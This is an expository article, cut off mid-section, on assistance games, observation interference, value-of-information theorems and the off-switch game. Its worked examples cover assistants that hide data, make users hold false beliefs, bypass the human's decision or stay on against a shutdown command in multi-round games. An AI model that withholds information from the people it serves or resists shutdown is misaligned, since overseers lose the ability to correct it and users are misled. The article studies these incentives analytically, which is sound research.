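# When an AI assistant that shares a person's utility gains from informing her, and when from concealing

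## What does it mean for an assistant to share a person's utility, and to inform or conceal?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. Researchers use it to work out how an assistant would behave if it had no goal besides the person's, including how much information it would let her see before she makes a decision that affects them both.

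Suppose a researcher needs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. If her assistant runs the installer with logging off, the screen stays blank whether or not the installation works. If it turns logging on first, she sees a message of success or failure. The installation is equally likely to work either way. She then decides whether to launch her experiment, which hurts her more on a broken installation than it helps her on a working one. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this case and finds that the assistant turns logging on in the best plan for the pair.

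An assistant that wants exactly what a person wants should want her well informed, since she then chooses better for both of them. But Emmons and colleagues prove that there are exceptions, and stating them takes care with ordinary words such as "share" and "conceal".

### Sharing a reward without knowing it

The original assistance game, usually called CIRL, comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot in CIRL shares a person's utility in the narrow sense that its payoff is her actual reward. If she wants coffee, it scores well when she gets some. A robot that instead adopted her preferences as its own could watch her drink coffee every sleepy morning, infer that coffee is good, and set about getting coffee for itself, which nobody wants. The CIRL robot has one fixed goal, that she does well by her own standards, and it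 gets better at serving that goal as it learns what her standards are.

Economists study a related problem, in which an employer has to motivate an employee who has desires of his own. The assistant in an assistance game has no desires of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute all misalignment between the two players to differences in what they know.

The assistant doesn't know the value of a parameter, θ (theta), that fixes the person's preferences. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the person and the assistant make office supplies, and the reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q. At θ = 0.9, a paperclip is worth nine times as much as a staple. The assistant knows the formula and how likely each value of θ is, but only the person knows which value is hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold θ fixed for the whole game. *Provably Optimal Learning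 Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has a version in which θ can change from round to round, as people's preferences do.

An assistant that shares a person's reward may still fail to help her. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave no help to a simulated human in a building game. The paper suggests this happened because the reward also depends on the human's actions, which the assistant influences only indirectly, so the reward is a very noisy signal to learn from. Most theorems about assistance games don't address this difficulty because they describe assistants that already play well.

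### The game in symbols

CIRL has a second simplification: both players see the whole state of the world at every step. The partially observable assistance game, or POAG, drops it. Each player now sees only part of the state, and the two parts can differ. These are the ingredients, with the installation case beside them:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the installation case |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | CUDA works, or it does not |
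| Aᴴ, Aᴬ | actions open to the human and to the assistant | launch or hold back; install with logging off or on |
| T | chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions | chance that the installation works |
| Θ | possible values of θ | for instance, how much a failed run costs her |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) | reward that both players receive | gain or loss from the experiment |
| Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ | observations open to each player | blank screen, "success", "failure" |
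| O | chance of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions | with logging off, a blank screen for certain |
| P₀ | distribution of the starting state and θ | CUDA not yet on the machine |
| γ | discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1 | no discount over so few steps |

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. At each step, both players choose an action, the state changes according to T, each player receives an observation according to O, and both receive the same R. A policy, written πᴴ for the human and πᴬ for the assistant, maps everything the player has seen and done so far to a next action or to a probability distribution over actions.

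The change from CIRL makes it possible for the assistant to inform or conceal. In CIRL, the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. The assistant sees nothing of the world that she does not see, so it has no facts about the world to share or withhold. Instead, the human teaches and the assistant learns. A POAG allows information to pass in both directions. Emmons and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues had already allowed for partial observation in a 2020 definition of assistance games, but had not studied its consequences.

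Because POAGs are more general than CIRL games, their best plans are harder to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best plans in CIRL reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. POAGs have no such shortcut. Finding their best plans is NEXP-hard, so in the worst cases no computer can feasibly do it once the game is large. The theorems therefore describe what the best plans would look like but don't provide a way to compute them.

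The assistant has no private information if some function f maps each of the human's observations to the assistant's own, f(oᴴ) = oᴬ. Anyone who knew what she saw could then work out what the assistant saw. In the installation case, the assistant has no private information if it reads only the screen that she reads, but it has some if it can also inspect the installed files.

A policy is a *best response* when it gives the highest expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴬₜ; θ)], against one fixed policy of the other player. An *optimal policy pair* gives the highest expected total when both policies are free to vary. In an optimal pair each policy is a best response to the other, but two policies can be best responses to each other without being optimal. Suppose the researcher has resolved never to launch, whatever the screen shows. Logging then makes no difference, so leaving it off is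 a best response. With logging off, never launching is a best response for her, because a blind launch loses on average. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, but both would do better if the assistant turned logging on and she read the log. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Real people and assistants rarely get to coordinate this way, and a game may have several optimal pairs, where combining the human's policy from one with the assistant's policy from another is not optimal.

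### When one signal tells more than another

The usual standard for comparing how informative two signals are goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. By this standard, a thermometer that shows 22 degrees is more informative than a display that shows only "warm" or "cold". Anyone with the thermometer can work out the word by a simple rule, say "warm" from 15 degrees up, but nobody can recover the reading from the word, since "warm" covers both 16 and 31 degrees. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way.

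The rule that turns the better signal into the worse one may also involve chance. A faulty display that shows the wrong word one time in ten adds noise to a correct display, and such a degraded signal is called a *garbling*. Emmons and colleagues define a signal P as at least as informative as P̂ if there is a random procedure F such that, in every state s, feeding F an observation from P yields observations distributed exactly as P̂ would give them in s. P is strictly more informative if, also, no such procedure turns P̂ into P. The same F must work in every state because the person who applies it does not know the state. A display of "warm or cold" and a display of "wet or dry" cannot be ranked, because neither can be produced from the other.

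This standard is used instead of, say, a count of facts because it matches usefulness. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, adopted Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman's idea that one experiment is more informative than another if, for any decision, it allows every result the other allows. He showed that this always holds when adding noise to the first experiment can reproduce the second. He proved the converse only for two possible states and left the general case open. By 1953 Sherman and Stein had proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

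"At least as useful" allows for ties, as shown by an example from the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), adapted here to use thermometers instead of abstract signals. Warm and cold weather are equally likely, and a thermometer is right three times in four. Someone who earns 1 for guessing the weather correctly and 0 otherwise expects 1/2 without the thermometer and 3/4 with it. A second, independent thermometer of the same kind adds nothing, because she guesses as before if the two agree and has even odds if they disagree. Now suppose she can decline to guess, for a payoff of 0, and loses 4 if she guesses wrong. With one thermometer, a guess is worth 3/4 − 4 × 1/4 = −1/4, so she declines. Two thermometers that agree are right nine times in ten, which makes a guess worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. They agree five times in eight, and she declines when they don't, so the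 pair is worth about 0.31 to her, while a single thermometer is worth nothing. More information in Blackwell's sense never hurts a person who decides alone and makes no mistakes, but whether it helps her depends on the decision.

### Interference

In the installation case, the two signals are easy to rank. The researcher can ignore a log message and know only what a blank screen would have told her, but she cannot recover the message from a blank screen. The assistant that leaves logging off therefore gives her the less informative signal, though it remains to be settled whether that counts as concealment.

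Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the state of the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a strictly more informative signal whatever she did. Leaving logging off qualifies even though it was off to begin with, because the definition compares the action with what else the assistant could have done.

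Requiring an equivalent alternative excludes ordinary trade-offs. Suppose logging slowed the installation so much that the researcher missed a deadline. An assistant that left logging off would be giving up some information to save her time, which is sometimes sensible. Withholding information counts as interference only when the assistant could have provided it without changing the other effects or the reward.

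Emmons and colleagues acknowledge flaws in the definition. It doesn't account for what the human already knows. If she has seen her operating system's version number, which never changes, keeping her from seeing it again can still count as interference. Conversely, an assistant might replace a new and useful message with that same version number without this counting as interference, because it had no way to show her both. They call these flaws minor because none of their results depends on them. That seems fair for the theorems, but anyone who wanted to use the definition to test a working product would have to repair it first.

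It also applies to one act at a time, regardless of the plan behind it. An act that removes information when considered alone can still inform someone who knows in which situations the assistant does it. The first serious exception to the rule that a shared goal favours openness depends on this.

### Why interference is not yet deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because of two propositions about calibration. A person's beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things she gives a 25% chance happen 25% of the time. By their Proposition 2.2, a human who knows the assistant's fixed policy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world from what she observes. The proof treats the assistant as part of her environment. She counts its observations and actions among the things hidden from her, then applies the ordinary rules of probability,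 which work the same way whether or not the assistant interferes.

Suppose the installation works half the time. The assistant can see the outcome, and it blanks the screen after every failure and after one success in three. The screen is therefore blank after 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of all installations, and a quarter of those blanks hide a success. A researcher who knows this policy and sees a blank screen correctly puts the chance of a working installation at 25%, though she knows less than she would if she had seen the log. A colleague who assumes the blank means nothing stays at 50%, twice the correct figure.

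Proposition 2.3 extends the result to an assistant that changes its policy between rounds, provided the human knows its starting policy and how it updates. The result also holds if she has only calibrated probabilities over the policies it might have. These conditions are demanding, since hardly anyone who uses a commercial assistant knows its policy, and few could say whether their guesses about it are calibrated. The propositions establish that interference *need not* mislead, but whether it misleads a given user depends on what she knows about the assistant.

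Definitions of deception start from a false belief. In 2023, Ward and colleagues defined deception for structural causal games, which model games as diagrams of cause and effect. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates the definition, one player deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not itself believe the proposition. *AI Deception* (2025) drops the requirement of intention and defines deception functionally, as a signal that systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. Interference requires only that the sender give a worse signal when it could have given a better one without giving anything up, so it can occur without intention or false belief.

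Concealing information can amount to deception even when the person's probabilities are calibrated. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that Ward and colleagues infer beliefs from behaviour, so a player accepts a proposition if it acts as though it were certain that the proposition is true. Suppose the researcher knows the assistant's policy, under which a blank screen means a 90% chance that the installation works. She launches when she sees a blank screen, as she would after a success message, and one time in ten the machine is broken. Her 90% estimate is calibrated over many launches, but by the behavioural test she has a false belief each time it is broken. If the assistant saw the failure and blanked the screen to make her launch, it deceived her.

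An assistant that shares her reward loses as much from the failed run as she does, but one with a different objective might gain from doing this.

### The question

So the useful thing to ask about any assistant is not which label fits its conduct but what it stands to gain: given its objective and its beliefs, does its expected payoff rise or fall as the human learns more? In symbols, let Uᴬ be whatever the assistant maximises, and let aᴴ(σ) be what the human does after she sees a signal σ. The assistant's stake in that signal is

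W(σ) = Eᴬ[Uᴬ(s, aᴴ(σ))],

where the superscript on E means that the assistant computes the average with its own beliefs. Take any garbling σ′ of σ. If W(σ) is larger than W(σ′), the assistant gains from informing her, and if W(σ′) is larger, it gains from keeping her in the dark. In the off-switch game, the simplest setting for this comparison, the only thing she decides is whether the assistant may go ahead.

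In the installation case, Uᴬ is her own reward, the two players agree on the odds, she draws the right conclusion from the log, and the assistant knows nothing beyond what the log would show her. Under these conditions, the log is better as measured by W. Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold, and the comparison can then change sign.

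## Why does an assistant with the human's goal gain from an informed human?

Leave the assistant out for a moment and give the researcher in the installation case some numbers. Launching the experiment is worth 10 to her if the installation works and −20 if it is broken, and holding back is worth 0. If she thinks the installation works with probability μ, a launch is worth

10μ − 20(1 − μ) = 30μ − 20,

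which is a straight line in μ. Holding back is a flat line at 0. She takes whichever is higher, so the best she can expect at belief μ is

v(μ) = max(30μ − 20, 0).

The graph of v is flat up to μ = 2/3, where she changes her mind, and rises from there. With more options the graph would have more straight pieces, but it would still bend only upwards, because the highest of several straight lines always does. A function with this shape is *convex*. Tamuz builds the theory of valuable information on the convexity of v in *The Value and Cost of Information* (2026).

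### Why a free signal never hurts

Suppose μ = 0.7. If she decides without reading the log, she launches, with an expected utility of 1. If she reads the log first, then seven times in ten she sees a success message, becomes certain, launches and gets 10. Three times in ten she sees a failure, holds back and gets 0. Her expected utility is then 7.

Her two possible beliefs after reading are 1 and 0, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.7, the belief she started with. This holds for anyone who updates correctly. If she could foresee that the log would on average make her more optimistic, she ought to be more optimistic already. Jensen's inequality does the rest: the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. With q for her belief after the signal,

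E[v(q)] ≥ v(E[q]) = v(μ).

The left side is her expected utility if she decides after seeing the signal, and the right side is her expected utility if she decides before. The difference, here 7 − 1 = 6, is the value of information. With a log that gave the right message only 80% of the time, her expected utility would still be 4.4. A rumour that moved her belief to 0.68 or 0.72 with equal chance would have no value, because she would launch either way and v is a straight line between those two beliefs.

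We can also use Jensen's inequality to compare a signal with a noisier version of it, because her belief after seeing the noisier version is an average of the beliefs she might have held after seeing the original. Blackwell proved his result about added noise this way.

In philosophy, the result came from a puzzle about betting. A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why someone backing a horse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows about the race to one based only on the jockey, if each is correct relative to its evidence. I. J. Good answered him in 1967 with a proof that Torsell (2024) sets out line by line in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A person who waits for the evidence can pick the best act for each possible finding, whereas one who decides beforehand must pick a single act for all of them. The person who waits can still pick that single act, so she does at least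 as well, and she does strictly better unless one act is best whatever the evidence shows.

Good had predecessors. Leonard Savage published a proof in 1954, and Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, made a closely related argument in 1931. Ramsey (1990) preceded them both with *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note published sixty years after his death.

### What the theorem takes for granted

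The signal must take little or no effort to use. If a log took a week to read, the researcher could easily lose more by reading it than the 6 it is worth.

She must also draw the right conclusion from the information. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) describes a gamble that gains 20 or loses 30 at even odds. It is worth taking only if the chance of winning exceeds 60%. A signal either rules out a win or raises its chance to 9/16, about 56%, so she should decline in both cases. If she overreacts to the good news and puts the chance at 5/8, she accepts and, at the true odds, loses 1.875 on average. Without the signal she would have declined and lost nothing. Underreacting can waste information, but it can't leave her worse off than if she had seen none.

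To benefit from a message, the human must also choose the best act after updating her beliefs. A researcher who launches out of habit gains nothing from a failure message, however well she understands it.

Her beliefs must also not matter to her for their own sake. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She can find out who the villain is at no cost, but knowing would ruin the novel. She would then pick the biography, which she likes less than an unspoiled novel, so she is better off not finding out.

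In a stranger case of Schwarz's, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take with no reason to prefer either, and puts a dollar in that box. A note names the box with the dollar and is right nine times in ten. Someone who ignores the note takes the predicted box and gets the dollar. Someone who reads it will follow it, and gets only 90 cents on average. Good's proof assumes that nobody has arranged the payoffs around the chooser's ignorance, as the psychologist has here.

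When these assumptions hold, the result also applies to an assistant that shares the researcher's payoff and beliefs. Its stake W(σ) in a signal is the same average E[v(q)] that she would compute for herself, so it gains as much from the log as she does.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this reasoning to ask whether an assistant would let a person turn it off. The assistant has some action in mind, worth u to her. She knows u, and the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The game then runs as follows:

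1. The assistant acts at once, which gives both players u; or switches itself off, which gives both 0; or tells her what it proposes to do and waits.
2. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead, for u, or switches it off, for 0.

Acting at once is worth E[u] to the assistant, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a rational human, she allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)]. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

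Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds because max(u, 0) is never below u or 0, so its average can't be below E[u] or 0. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to the convex function max(u, 0). As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, her decision gives the assistant information about whether u is positive. If the assistant thinks u could be positive or negative, the gain is strictly positive, however confident it is that the action is good.

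Suppose the action's utility u is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, switching off is worth 0, and deferring to her is worth 7. Deferring gains 6 over acting at once because she prevents the expected loss of 0.3 × 20. If the two outcomes were equally likely, acting would be worth −5 on average, so without her the assistant would do best to switch itself off. Deferring would then gain 0.5 × 10 = 5, because she would let the action go ahead whenever it was good.

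Using the researcher's numbers from the launch decision, suppose the assistant has seen the log, she has not, and the launch is up to her. If the assistant tells her nothing, she decides based on the average utility and gets max(E[u], 0) = 1. If it tells her what it saw, she gets E[max(u, 0)] = 7. Informing her therefore gains 6, the same Δ as deferring, because in both cases the player who decides has the information.

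The argument for informing her is weaker than this symmetry suggests, though. An assistant that knows u and is free to act can act when u is positive and stop when it is negative, which also gets it 7 without telling her anything. The shared goal gives it a reason to inform her if the decision is hers, but no reason to leave the decision with her. She keeps the decision in the original game because she knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that condition in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that when each player knows something the other doesn't, even a perfectly rational human may not get to make the final decision.

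### How much the assistant gains

The size of Δ depends on how much doubt the assistant has. If its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, then

E[max(u, 0)] = mΦ(m/d) + dφ(m/d),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x and φ(x) is the height of its bell curve at x. For m = d = 1 this comes to 0.841 + 0.242, or about 1.08, against 1 for acting at once.

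| Assistant's belief about u | Best without her | Deferring | Gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (chance 0.7) or −20 (chance 0.3) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| normal, mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 1 | 1.396 | 0.396 |
| normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| normal, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 3.0004 | 0.0004 |
| certain that u = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gain grows with the spread of the assistant's belief about u and shrinks as the mean of that belief moves away from zero in either direction. It is zero in the last row, where the assistant is certain of u. There the assistant already knows what she will decide and learns nothing from her decision, so the gain is max(u, 0) − max(u, 0) = 0, and it does equally well whether it consults her or bypasses her.

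Mistakes can easily disrupt this indifference. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's mistake in the assistant's model of the human's reward can remove the assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The human's own mistakes can disrupt the indifference even when the assistant's model is right.

### When the human errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

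The human lets an action worth u go ahead with probability π(u). If the assistant is certain that u is positive, deferring loses an expected u(1 − π(u)), because she may stop a good action by mistake. If it is certain that u is negative, deferring loses an expected |u|π(u), because she may let a bad action through. (The paper's formula swaps these two cases, but the conclusion drawn from it is right.) An assistant that is certain of the sign of u therefore defers only to a human who never makes mistakes. At u = 10, a 1% chance of a mistaken shutdown makes deferring worth 9.9, less than the 10 the assistant gets by acting.

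The more uncertain the assistant is about an action's value, the more error it can tolerate from her before it stops deferring. Suppose she makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake. In the two-outcome example, an error rate of 10% lowers the value of deferring from 7 to 5.7, still far above the action's average value of 1, and the assistant defers as long as she errs less than about 46% of the time. With the normal belief of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it stops deferring once she errs more than about 7% of the time. The action's average value is the same in both cases, but in the second the assistant has much less to learn from her.

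In the model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, she errs mostly when little is at stake: π(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. For a normal belief they prove that

Δ = d²E[π′(u)] − |m|Pr(C).

C is the event that she overrides what the assistant would have done by itself, and π′(u) is how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better. The term |m|Pr(C) is what the assistant would lose if the overrides came at random. The other term is d², the variance of the assistant's belief, multiplied by E[π′(u)], which measures how well her decisions track u. To derive the formula, suppose m is positive, so that Δ = E[π(u)u] − m. For a normal variable, E[π(u)u] = mE[π(u)] + d²E[π′(u)]. Subtracting m leaves d²E[π′(u)] − m(1 − E[π(u)]), where 1 − E[π(u)] is Pr(C), the chance that she stops the action.

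Since d² multiplies the favourable term, designers could encourage deference by making the assistant very unsure of itself, but this can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the assistant gets a noisy reading of the customer's preferences. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

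### What it costs to ask

All of this assumes that consulting the human has no downside. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, object that she has to spend time and effort on each proposal while the assistant waits. They describe a household robot that, before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, asks whether it should shut off.

If each consultation costs c, deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)] − c, and the assistant defers only when

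E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0) > c.

Δ still can't be negative, but the assistant now asks only if Δ exceeds c, the utility lost by asking. In the two-outcome example, it asks as long as c is below 6. With the normal belief of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the limit is 0.083. If it faces a hundred such actions and c is 0.1 per question, asking every time yields about 98.3 and never asking yields 100. An assistant that is certain of u was indifferent when c was zero, and now strictly prefers not to ask.

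Freedman and Gleave hesitate to call it a fault when the robot skips the question. The robot still values her feedback and shuts down if she tells it to, and people would probably prefer it. The question would burden her, and the assistant counts that burden because it shares her reward. Skipping the question also isn't observation interference, since asking would lower the reward. The burden can outweigh the value of the information, but that doesn't make her ignorance an advantage.

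The accuracy of the assistant's doubt matters much more when asking reduces utility. If asking doesn't reduce utility, an assistant with the slightest doubt about the sign of u will consult a rational human, even if it is badly overconfident. Otherwise, it has to estimate Δ, the gain from consulting her, using the same beliefs she might have corrected. Suppose the evidence warrants a standard deviation of 2 around a mean of 1, but the assistant believes the standard deviation is 0.5. Consulting her is worth about 0.4, but the assistant estimates 0.004. If asking reduces utility by an amount between those two figures, the assistant fails to ask when it should, and it expects no loss from this.

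Freedman and Gleave also question the assumption that the game has only one round. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. The assistant proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose something else, because it has learned only that the first action was bad. This problem arises because she can only answer "go ahead" or "shut off". If she can also say "wait", she can reject a proposal without ending the game, and if she still says "shut off", the assistant has nothing to gain by staying on.

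## When must an optimal assistant hide data to tell the human something?

Some assistants can tell the human something only by changing what she sees, and a change that adds one fact may remove another. Emmons and colleagues prove that such an assistant must sometimes hide data from her, even when both act optimally. An assistant without private information never needs to hide data.

### An assistant that knows nothing extra

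In Emmons and colleagues' version of the installation case, running the experiment yields +1 if the installation works and −2 if it is broken. With logging off, the researcher doesn't run it and the pair gets 0. With logging on, she runs it only after a success message, and the pair gets 0.5 on average.

Theorem 4.2 generalises this. In any POAG where the assistant has no private information, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never takes an observation-interfering action and the human *observes naively*, taking what she sees at face value. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she acts as though the temperature were 37 degrees and doesn't wonder what the assistant meant by showing it to her.

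The proof starts from an optimal pair of policies in which neither player randomises. One always exists, because the players share a payoff and forget nothing. Wherever the assistant interferes, the proof replaces its action with the more informative alternative, which by definition has the same effects and the same reward. The human can then use the procedure F to turn the better signal into the worse one herself, and act as her old policy would have. The new pair has the same payoff as the old one, so it is also optimal.

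To imitate her old policy, she has to know when the assistant would have interfered, because only then should she add noise. She can tell because the assistant has no private information, so she can work out everything it has seen, and its policy is deterministic. If F is random, she must also remember the noisy signals she drew earlier, since her old policy may depend on them. A policy in a POAG can't store these signals, so Emmons and colleagues use a lemma showing that for every policy that stores extra information, there is one that doesn't and behaves the same way. Under the second policy, she computes at each step how likely each possible set of stored information would be, given what she has seen and done, and draws an action accordingly.

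The theorem guarantees at least one optimal pair without interference, but other optimal pairs may include it. If a failed run carried no penalty, the researcher could run the experiment regardless of the log's contents, and logging would make no difference.

As worded, the theorem needs another condition. Suppose the installer can be run in two ways. The first shows both players "success" or "failure". The second shows the researcher a full log, which contains the same result and the cause of any failure, but shows the assistant nothing. If the assistant has to take the next step alone and the researcher can't pass on what she read, the pair does best with the first way. Yet the first way counts as interference, and the assistant has no private information, since she can always work out what it saw. The proof doesn't cover this case because it considers how replacing the first way with the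 second changes the researcher's observations, but not how it changes the assistant's. Requiring the alternative to leave the assistant's observations unchanged would exclude the case. Theorems 4.5 and 4.7, discussed below, need the same condition, though none of the paper's examples is affected.

### Speaking by deletion

Now the assistant knows something the researcher doesn't. She asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software on the machine. It can't send her a message and can only remove entries before she sees the list. She then picks a version, and both players get a payoff of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

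Say four versions are available and two are compatible. If the assistant shows the human the full list, she has no reason to prefer any entry and succeeds half the time. If it removes the two incompatible versions, she succeeds whichever one she picks.

Emmons and colleagues' example has ten versions, and the assistant can hide any combination of them or none, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices. It doesn't see which versions are available, so it hides all the incompatible ones, whether or not they were on the list. This leaves exactly the versions that are both available and compatible, a set neither player could have worked out alone. If all combinations with at least one workable version are equally likely, the researcher succeeds about 53% of the time with the full list and always with the filtered one.

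Each of the 1,023 ways of hiding something is observation-interfering, because hiding nothing would have had the same effect on the machine and the same immediate reward, and she could have crossed out the same entries herself. Since hiding nothing earns less, the assistant interferes in every optimal pair. Proposition 4.4 shows that in some POAGs, every optimal pair requires the assistant to interfere at the action level, even though the human can observe naively. In this example, she picks an entry from the list as if it were complete and needs no secret code.

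A researcher who takes the filtered list at face value falsely believes that the missing versions are unavailable. This does her no harm if she has only one choice to make. But if she later upgrades her other software and one of the hidden versions becomes the right one, she won't look for it. The assistant's behaviour arguably meets the functional definition of deception in *AI Deception*, since it systematically produces a false belief that changes her choice in the assistant's favour, even though the change benefits her equally. A researcher who knows the assistant's policy avoids the mistake, because she understands that a missing version is either unavailable or incompatible.

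### Acts and policies

The researcher with the full list appears to have more information, yet she does worse. This seems to contradict the result that a free signal never hurts someone who draws the right conclusions from it and acts on them.

There is no contradiction, because Blackwell's standard can't rank the two lists, so the value-of-information result doesn't apply to the choice between them. Under that standard, one list is a garbling of the other if she could produce it from the other by a noise-adding procedure that works without knowledge of the state. If the assistant always hid versions 2 and 3, she could produce its list by crossing those versions off the full one. But it hides the incompatible versions, and she would have to know which those are, so the filtered list isn't a garbling of the full list. The full list isn't a garbling of the filtered one either, because she can't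 tell why a version is missing.

Emmons and colleagues therefore introduce a second definition, which accounts for how the assistant's choices depend on what it knows. The assistant's policy *interferes at the policy level* if, at some time step, another rule for choosing actions would have had the same effects on the world and the same reward, but given the human a strictly more informative signal about the state, whatever her own policy. The rule "hide the incompatible versions" interferes at the action level but not at the policy level.

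The second definition also includes behaviour that looks innocent at the level of acts. Suppose the assistant knows that a door is locked. If it tried the handle where the human could see, she would learn this too. If it doesn't try the handle, the world ends up in the same state but she has less information, so this is interference under the second definition.

Every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level (Theorem 4.7). The argument is again that a better-informed human can imitate her old policy. But an assistant with finitely many actions still has infinitely many policies, because it can randomise, so replacing each policy with a more informative one might never end.

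The proof avoids this by measuring the human's remaining uncertainty with entropy, −Σ P(s) log P(s), where P(s) is the probability she gives to state s. When the installation is equally likely to work or not, her entropy is 1 bit with logging off and 0 with it on. It averages about 0.54 bits under the policy that blanks the screen after every failure and one success in three. At each time step, the proof selects, from the rules that belong to some optimal pair, one that leaves her with the lowest average entropy. Such a rule exists because average entropy varies continuously and the set of optimal rules includes its boundary. A strictly more informative rule would also be optimal, by the imitation argument, and would give lower average entropy than the selected rule, so no such rule can exist.

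The lowest-entropy policy may still interfere constantly at the action level. In one of the paper's examples, the human sees a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has various hints about the temperature and can replace the number with its best estimate in degrees. Each replacement removes the original signal and, considered alone, is interference. But someone who knows what the assistant is doing learns more about the weather from its estimates than from the original numbers.

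Passing the policy-level test is only weak evidence that an assistant is useful. The assistant that always shows the full version list also passes, because no way of hiding entries would let the researcher reconstruct every full list and learn something more. Yet it achieves about half the utility of the assistant that filters the list. The test rules out withholding information without telling her something else in return, but it doesn't consider whether she can use the information she gets.

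She also can't apply it by looking at a single list. An assistant that hides incompatible versions and one that hides every version its maker would rather not support could produce identical lists on a given day. To tell them apart, she would have to know the policy or compare many of the lists with what was left out.

### If the assistant can just say so

The assistant has a reason to filter the list only because it can't talk to the human. If it could write "only the second and fourth versions are compatible" under the full list, she would succeed every time. Theorem 4.5 extends this to any POAG with a free channel from the assistant to the human that can carry everything the assistant observes. Such a game has an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere, even at the action level, and the human observes naively. In the proof, the assistant reports its full observation at every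 step. The human then knows everything it knows, so the argument for an assistant without private information applies.

Emmons and colleagues question how widely the theorem applies in practice. It assumes that reading messages takes no time or effort, but it does. The human also has to understand the messages and act on them reliably, and they expect that people and assistants will sometimes fail to understand each other. They conclude that interference matters in practice even for assistants that can send text.

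To put the first doubt in numbers, suppose reading the assistant's note lowers the researcher's payoff by c. She then gets 1 − c from the full list with the note and 1 from the filtered list, so on this count any positive c makes filtering better. With only two entries to rule out, c is tiny, and the note is probably still worth reading because it also spares her the false belief about availability. With thousands of search results, the case for filtering is stronger. Emmons and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already search the web and return only summaries. Nobody would want a note on every page that such an assistant had read and discarded.

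They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the version list, a line such as "6 incompatible versions hidden" with a button to show them would take a second to read. It would correct her belief about which versions are available while keeping almost all of the filter's benefit.

Communication also makes good plans easier to find. If both players share everything they know, the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with partial information. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is still hard in the worst case but probably easier than the original game.

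### How much to hide

In the version list, the assistant can hide every bad option without removing anything the researcher needs. Usually she also knows something about the options, and she can't use what she knows about an option that is hidden. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a choice among five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its utility is their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of none, some, or all of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products (0 to 4), and the human chooses among the rest.

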